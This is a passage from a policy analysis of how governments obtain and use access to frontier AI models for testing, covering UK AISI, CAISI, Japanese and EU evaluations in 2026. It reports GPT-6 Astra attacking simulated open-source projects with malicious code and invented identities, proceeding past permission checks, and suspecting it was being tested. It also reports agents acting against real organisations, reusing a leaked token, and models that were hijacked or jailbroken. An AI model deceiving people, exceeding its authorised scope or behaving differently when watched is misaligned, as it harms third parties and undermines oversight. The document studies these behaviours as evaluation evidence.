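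The institute later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved further into its development. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That increase is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions were equally good and had succeeded nine times between them, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. But the new checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts, which a model is very unlikely to do by luck.

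OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, although only on a network without active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out. Because the institute had access to both companies' models, it could compare them on a private test that neither company had designed. A developer can't easily make this comparison itself, and it can't make it at all for unreleased models unless a rival cooperates.

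The results are good evidence of access and of the institute's skill in building tests, but they show much less about the terms of access. Outsiders can't learn from the published scores how long the institute had the model, whether Anthropic changed anything in response, or whether the institute asked for something it didn't get. There are similar gaps for other Anthropic models. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications, includes a November 2025 study of whether models act against their users' intentions. The study covered a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that the institute received the model before its release, but not how long before.

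### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to have government agencies test the model. It released Astra on 3 September and confirmed the Critical rating.

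At least one agency, UK AISI, tested Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released at launch, includes the institute's findings on whether the model would attack outsiders while trying to solve a problem. UK AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

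In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated open-source software projects. It wrote malicious code, offered it as a contribution, and invented identities to deceive the developers. In some cases it made honest contributions first to win their trust. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

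The institute could also read Astra's raw reasoning, and its findings depend on that access. The model often considered whether an action was within the scope of the exercise and sometimes went ahead anyway. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only replies it had recognised as automated. It also frequently suspected that its surroundings were simulated, which a tester who saw only its actions could not have known. The institute acknowledged that if Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

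The test was based on real incidents. In July 2026, agents under test at UK AISI acted against real people and organisations. The institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. OpenAI described two unsanctioned actions by its GPT-5.6 Sol model, one of which was reusing an access token that another company's agent had left in public. A government that asks for powerful models without their safeguards also takes on this kind of risk, and developers will presumably consider the episode when they decide what to provide next.

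UK AISI tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a much harder network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weakness planted by the institute for models to find, and it followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a company. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

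OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November. The model broke into the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
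| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes that nobody had intended. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

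Two conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the result does not show that someone using the public version with its safeguards on could break into a real company. Because of the error, we can't tell how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the newer models have clearly improved. The institute deserves credit for disclosing the error.

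The exercise shows that a short period of access can be enough if the preparation is long. The institute had four days, a fifth of the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend even for minor updates. It could use them well because the network was ready and it could run many attempts at once. A run of GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so there would have been time for only about two if the institute had done them one after another. Four days would be far too short for a trial of whether a model helps people grow a pathogen, however well the institute had prepared.

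The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models so far. The institute expects to test other companies' models, but that will depend on what those companies provide.

### The record of delivery

The table lists eight cases, including the joint evaluations of Sonnet and o1. "Unknown" means the public accounts described here do not settle the point.

| Model and tester | Time with the model | Version | Safeguards | Depth beyond ordinary queries | Who published | Did the release change? |
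|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US and UK, 2024 | Unknown | Pre-release | On for the jailbreak tests; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Both institutes | Unknown |
| o1, US and UK, 2024 | Unknown | Early version with faults | Some planned protections missing | Unknown | Both institutes | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, UK, 2025 | None before release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google, in a reply to Time | No; the UK got it too late |
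| OpenAI's biological safeguards, UK, 2025 | Unknown; repeated rounds | Prototypes and helpful-only models | Some switched off | Internal guidance, monitors' reasoning | OpenAI | Fixes made; timing unclear |
| Anthropic's safeguards, US and UK, 2025 | Unknown; repeated rounds | Prototypes and several configurations | From none to full | Classifier scores, internal documents | Anthropic | Fixes made; timing unclear |
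| Claude Mythos Preview, UK, 2026 | Unknown; at least two rounds | Preview and a newer checkpoint | Unknown | Unknown | UK AISI | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, behaviour tests, UK, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Raw reasoning | OpenAI, then UK AISI | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, UK, 2026 | Four days of testing; access may have been longer | Pre-release | Cyber safeguards off | Unknown | UK AISI | Unknown |

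Only the last row gives the length of access, which determines what kinds of test are possible. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra says that Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days, with a fast connection and visible reasoning for two of them. It also includes Apollo's warning that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's aims either way, because the time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. The report's section on UK AISI doesn't give a number of days, so readers can't judge whether a similar warning should apply.

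Depth of access can also vary between models from one company. OpenAI had not let Apollo read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so Apollo had to use the older GPT-5.5 when it compared how often models recognised that they were being tested. If a government records "visible reasoning" as a standing feature of its agreement with a developer, that record could be wrong for the developer's next model.

The column on changes to releases is nearly as empty. We know of repairs in two cases, both from the developer's own account. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in mid-November, shortly after the institute's tests. The institute's results supported that rating, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had them in time to use them.

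The cases are also not a representative sample. Most are British, partly because UK AISI publishes more about individual models than its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the terms of access are public for very few of them. xAI signed an agreement with CAISI that month, but outsiders can't tell from the signature alone which xAI models CAISI has received.

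### How developers choose what to mention

Developers wrote much of this record, so what they leave out matters. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a short summary and a long report on the same day, so the two can be compared directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven "most important things to know" about the model's safety, the third of which is that Astra is better than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope". The overview does not mention UK AISI or the simulated attacks.

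UK AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September. It found that Astra carried out these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's section on the institute's tests had given Astra's results without that comparison. OpenAI's launch announcement compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and credited Astra with "respecting task boundaries". Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, found something "unintentionally comical" in how the announcement compared the two models.

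Both findings can be true, since a model could behave better in daily work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem with an open internet connection. OpenAI's claim rests partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a narrow and unusually tempting situation. A minister who read only the summary would have learned about OpenAI's finding but not the institute's.

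OpenAI published the figure of 60 attacks in 499 runs in its full report, more than three weeks before the institute published anything, so developers' accounts are not simply advertising. Their bias depends on the document. Long technical reports contain unflattering results that launch announcements omit, which makes the reports the better place to start when finding out which governments tested a model. A researcher who checked only OpenAI's summary would have wrongly recorded that no government had tested Astra.

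Accounts of repairs have a different weakness in that they don't show how often developers act on what governments tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic could describe the 2025 flaws because they had fixed them. A company has good security reasons to keep quiet about a flaw that is still open, and commercial reasons to keep quiet about one it decided not to fix. We therefore know of some findings that led to a change, but not the total number of findings.

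The institutes' accounts are more independent, but the institutes face pressure too. UK AISI cannot compel anyone to give it the next model, which may make it reluctant to complain in public about late or limited access. In 2024 it described "real engagement" from companies, while the reports of refusals came from anonymous sources. Its publications are good evidence of the access it received but poor evidence of the access it was denied. Accounts are most reliable when both sides publish, as with GPT-6 Astra, because each can reveal what the other left out.

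## Testing without a developer's agreement

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, because anyone can download and run the published weights. It can also test a closed model without consent if the law lets it demand access. A count of agreements leaves out both routes. The American institute has often used the first. NIST lists at least five evaluations of particular models since September 2025, and all of those models came from Chinese developers with which it has announced no agreement.

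### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

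The differences in security were larger. CAISI tried to hijack agents built on each model. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

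CAISI's instructions to evaluate Chinese models came from President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the results by saying that "American AI dominates". Readers could reasonably wonder whether staff had picked tests that would support that message.

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it guarded against this suspicion by committing to a set of tests in advance, so it could not drop any on which the Chinese model did well (CAISI, 2026). It used nine benchmarks in five fields. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

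The disagreement came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. In PortBench, a private CAISI test, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 91%. DeepSeek may have trained on public questions or reported only its better results, and a private test guards against both. But V4 Pro may just be worse at this kind of programming, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

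To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts each model's ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests. But it gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill. V4 Pro's score of 32% on hacking puzzles was also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and used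 the same method to estimate the rest.

### GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21% | – | 38% | 41% | 57% |
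| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39% | 32% (estimate) | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench (private software test) | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can make the program run any code. These models score almost the same on the science questions but very differently on ExploitBench, so a government that used only older public tests would have missed most of the difference.

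The results on safeguards depended on how CAISI made the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build an attack as an agent. Testers who used only the questions would have rated its safeguards as good. Some results favoured the Chinese model, which makes bias less of a worry. For example, none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it worked.

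CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help, but it still relied on American developers to compare the model with the frontier. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their outside filters disabled and aren't available to the public. A government with equally good staff but without that access could have measured GLM-5.2 just as well, though it would have had more trouble working out how far the model was behind the frontier.

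UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro separately. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 of the institute's own short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company's network. This put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with the gaps of six to ten months the institute had measured in 2025. The set of short tasks now included eight at expert level, up from two in the 2024 exercises.

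Using different tests, both institutes concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a close outside estimate, placing the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

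The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were due, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main results were as follows.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
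|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The average steps and the code execution results support the conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models. The count of completed attempts is weaker evidence, because even a model that could finish the network 40% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. The one success still matters, because it shows that a model whose weights would soon be public could attack a small, weakly defended network without help once someone had given it initial access.

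UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged running only a "selective set" of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. The model's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as the other open models once its weights were released. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported.

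The assessment is good evidence that the institutes can work together quickly. The 2024 reports separated American and British results, but this one gave a single set of findings. That makes it easier to read but makes either institute harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell which staff ran which tests. Each side probably brought a test it knew, since The Last Ones is a British test and CAISI had already used ExploitBench on GLM-5.2.

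### How much of the available depth the institutes used

Downloading a model gives testers more than most access agreements are known to provide. They can fine-tune it, study its internals, remove its refusals and keep it indefinitely. They can also run classified tests without the developer seeing them. They still lack the training data and the company's internal documents.

CAISI used some of this freedom when it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on cloud servers under its own control. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that a faulty setup wasn't lowering the model's scores. It also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Testers who have to use a developer's service have less control over such settings and may not know when they change.

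But CAISI did not remove the model's built-in refusals or test versions from which others had removed them. It therefore called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities either, and thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly. When V4 Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's staff just tried again a few times.

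In cyber tests, this probably made little difference, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks. It matters more in biology, where CAISI's test recorded whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A minister therefore can't learn from the published results whether GLM-5.2 could help an amateur make a pathogen. Fine-tuning of the kind that Che and colleagues used would have given a better idea of the model's knowledge. It would have cost far more on a model as large as GLM-5.2, but CAISI had the weights and didn't need anyone's permission.

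UK AISI has examined more specialised models in greater depth. In October 2026, it assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering worked but that fine-tuning might undo it, a weakness testers could not have studied through an ordinary API. Some of AISI's safety research also depends on open weights. At least the British staff can therefore do more with a model's internals than the general evaluations of Chinese models suggest.

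### One benchmark in several laboratories

Japan would score zero on a count of agreements that promise access, but its institute published a detailed evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026. The institute used ExploitBench, as CAISI had done, so their results can be compared.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in the first run, well below its predecessor's 2.80. Staff read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that scores an attack, so it may have written working attacks without submitting them.

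The staff changed three settings in the software that passed tasks and results to GLM-5.3. They sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message, kept that reasoning in the record of the conversation, and stated explicitly that it should use its reasoning mode. The model's score rose to 8.34. It achieved arbitrary code execution in seven tasks and took control of the program's next instruction in another.

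| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | – |
| CAISI | 21.4%, later 24% | about 61% | 38.1% |
| Z.ai | – | about 54% | – |

Japan would have reported that one of the most dangerous open models available was almost harmless if it had kept its first settings, but its result with the revised settings was close to the developer's. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher at least partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan made one. Even so, the scores for GLM-5.2 range from 17.5% to 24% on the same 41 tasks, so a difference of a few points between models that two institutes tested separately means very little.

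The repair is better evidence of the Japanese team's skill than the final score. Like the British and American staff who fixed the faults in o1's tests, the team checked the logs before trusting a score. Outsiders had also already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking, and testers often lack such reports before a release. If the model had been secret, the team might have mistaken a low score for a real weakness in the model. The institute could not say which of its three changes had made the difference, because it had made them all at once.

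Governments have also arranged joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes that first met in San Francisco in 2024. A July 2025 exercise on AI agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. AISI described the exercise's purpose as "advancing methodologies". In early 2026 the network published a list of key practices and open questions, and its members continued that work in Seoul in July.

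Exercises of this kind are meant to harmonise methods, so they are a poor way to compare institutes. If every participant follows a shared procedure, the weaker ones benefit from the stronger ones' preparation, and similar results may only mean that everyone followed the instructions. To compare skill, institutes would need to test the same model independently, without seeing each other's settings, and the organisers would need to know already what the model could do. The game in which UK AISI staff looked for sandbagging models came close to this, but only one team took part. The Japanese and American results on GLM-5.3 came closer to a comparison between countries, although nobody had planned them as one.

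Taking part in the network is still weak evidence of an institute's capacity. Participants need some staff who can run an evaluation, and agreeing on methods should prevent mistakes like those in Japan's first run. But an institute could take part without being able to design a new test for a model nobody has seen.

### Speed, and the limits of testing open models

Release dates of open models are public, so readers can see how quickly a government evaluated them, which is rarely possible elsewhere. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the release and published it nine days later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. CAISI's assessment came out on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3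 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's report followed six weeks after CAISI's. On 2 October, before that report, the Japanese institute had published a finding, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced attack skills had spread to open models only to a limited extent. By then, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about five weeks.

Three weeks is an upper limit on how long CAISI needs, because nobody had set it a deadline. That would still be far too slow for a developer that allows a few days for testing before a launch. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week at most, but it covered less.

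The institutes did not need these developers' consent, but they also had to wait for them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, a government without special access could not examine the weights. Once they were public, anyone could download them, and no one could recall them, whatever testing found. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.

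A good evaluation of an open model shows that a government has capable staff, working software, enough computing power and some tests of its own. But universities and companies can do similar work. Fasano and colleagues, for example, who published their study through Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3 and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Government evaluations are most informative when they include something others lack, such as UK AISI's private tasks or experts from a security agency.

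These evaluations don't show whether the government could get access to the strongest closed models before release, or whether its tests would be hard enough for them. A test that suits a model six months behind the frontier may be too easy for the next closed model. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 completed it once three months later.

CAISI also has an incentive to publish on Chinese models, because it can do so without upsetting any developer that gives it access, and members of Congress value the results. Senator Budd's office (2026) praised this work in a letter about a reported order to stop CAISI publishing its findings. Evaluations of Chinese models may therefore make up a much larger share of CAISI's published work than of its work as a whole.

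### The European Union's power to demand access

A government could test closed models without an agreement if the law required developers to hand them over. The European Union's AI Act now includes such a power, which also covers foreign companies that supply the European market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that the European Commission and its AI Office gained on 2 August 2026 over general-purpose models, a category that includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can demand documents and information under Article 91, and under Article 92 they can evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary. They can also order a company to fix problems under Article 93 and fine it under Article 101.

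Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that evaluations can take place before release and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). No American or British memorandum with published terms gives the government comparable powers.

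By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information" and asked for answers, not access to a model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests came after the companies' agents had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

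Asking for documents first is reasonable because it takes few resources and the documents may show what needs testing. Four months is also a short time to judge a new power. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, so the first demand for a model could end in a dispute over jurisdiction. The threat of a demand may still help if it makes companies more willing to cooperate, though outsiders would have trouble seeing that effect.

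The Commission also has to know when to use the power. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI had a much larger technical staff and still needed outside help to build the Zero Energy network. The Commission's unit would probably have to hire contractors or borrow tests from other institutes to examine several leading models in depth. Until it publishes its own evaluation, its legal powers are evidence of the access it could obtain, but only weak evidence of what it could find.

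## When access and capacity moved apart

If access agreements measured testing capacity, the two would rise and fall together. Natural experiments, in which events change one but not the other, can test this. Testing capacity depends partly on what a government controls and partly on access that others grant. Between July and October 2026, Britain temporarily lost some of both, while the number of developers it had agreements with stayed at four. In the United States, that number rose from two to five while the centre that signed the agreements had little money and kept losing its directors.

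### Britain loses early access to American models

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved American organisations only. UK AISI did not get it before the release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute, although Politico had reported something similar about Claude 3 in 2024. OpenAI was still cooperating with UK AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which could have been true even though the institute had no access to the company's most powerful model.

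At first this looked like Anthropic's own decision. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) said the company had "declined" to submit the model. Another explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the story to two unnamed people, one a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

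The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This is a plausible reason for a delay, because a model that is good at hacking can find flaws in government networks that officials need time to fix. The official also told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That claim is harder to reconcile with the testing of GPT-6 Astra. Either American agencies had finished with Astra before UK AISI received it, or the policy did not apply to every model.

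Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover these models. If UK AISI did not test them before launch, it could use them afterwards only as a customer would, unless the companies offered more.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes.

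| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Anthropic's announcement |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI launch three more models | Public launches |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Two unnamed sources |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg | One unnamed source |
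| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | Press report |
| 12 October | The British government says UK AISI is evaluating the latest models | Official press release |

The evidence for the request is fairly good because officials on both sides confirmed it, though all did so anonymously. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The wording of the request isn't public, so it is unclear how much pressure the companies were under. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" them to stop sharing models, while most other accounts call it a request.

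The reversal has less direct confirmation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that UK AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", but it named no models and did not mention the request. UK AISI's November test of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, is better evidence. It shows that OpenAI had resumed early access, but not whether Anthropic had.

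In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was about five weeks. How much this mattered depended on the model. Because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to selected organisations, a British test in October could still have come before a wider release. An October test of Opus 5.5 would have come too late to affect its launch.

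### The June limits on foreign users

The American government had restricted foreign access once before that year. On 12 June, a bureau of the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the bureau used its authority over exports of sensitive technology. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the directive as rare and reports that Anthropic revoked access to both models.

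Taken literally, "any foreign national" would include most of UK AISI's staff. The Brennan Center mentions neither the institute nor an exemption for allied governments, so it is unclear whether UK AISI actually lost access. If it did, it was for six weeks at most, because AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own laboratory by 25 July. Anthropic had also supplied the model with its cyber classifiers disabled, which gave AISI much more access than a customer would get.

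### Why access fell, and what follows from it

The September request may have had little to do with Britain. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In June it had asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". If the September request was part of a general policy, UK AISI lost access for reasons unrelated to its abilities, which makes the episode more useful as a natural experiment.

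The American policy explains more of UK AISI's loss of access than the incident at the institute in July does, though the incident may have contributed. Agents built on Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a test there. Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, about five weeks later, and it may have lost confidence in the institute's laboratory. If so, access would have fallen because the institute's own facilities were inadequate. Access and capacity would then have moved together, making the case less useful. But Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in general, and OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved in the July test, continued to supply UK AISI in early September.

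Under either explanation, the number of agreements would not have revealed the change in access. No report suggests that Britain or any developer ended a memorandum in September, so an observer would have counted four before the request, during it and after the reversal. Meanwhile, the institute went from testing Anthropic's most powerful model with its filters off to having no access to the successor. Google may also have held models back. Butcher's account includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, but Politico's story named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google did hold models back, it did so despite the "priority technical access" promised in its memorandum with Britain, which is Britain's only published promise of access.

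Supporters of counting could fairly reply that access came back within weeks, and that agreements are meant to describe a lasting relationship rather than its state on a particular day. UK AISI's reputation may have helped Narayan win the argument in Washington, in which case its capacity helped restore its access. But a government needs access when a dangerous model is about to be released, and good access during the rest of the year won't help if the gap falls then.

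The episode also shows the limits of legislation as a remedy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give UK AISI the power to compel companies to share models. But such a law couldn't override an American export control. A company that faced both would have to break one or leave the British market. The European Commission could face the same problem if it demanded an American model under the AI Act.

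### UK AISI pauses its riskiest cyber tests

In the July incident, by contrast, UK AISI kept its access but could not safely use all of it. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Staff shut down every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. The test had compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

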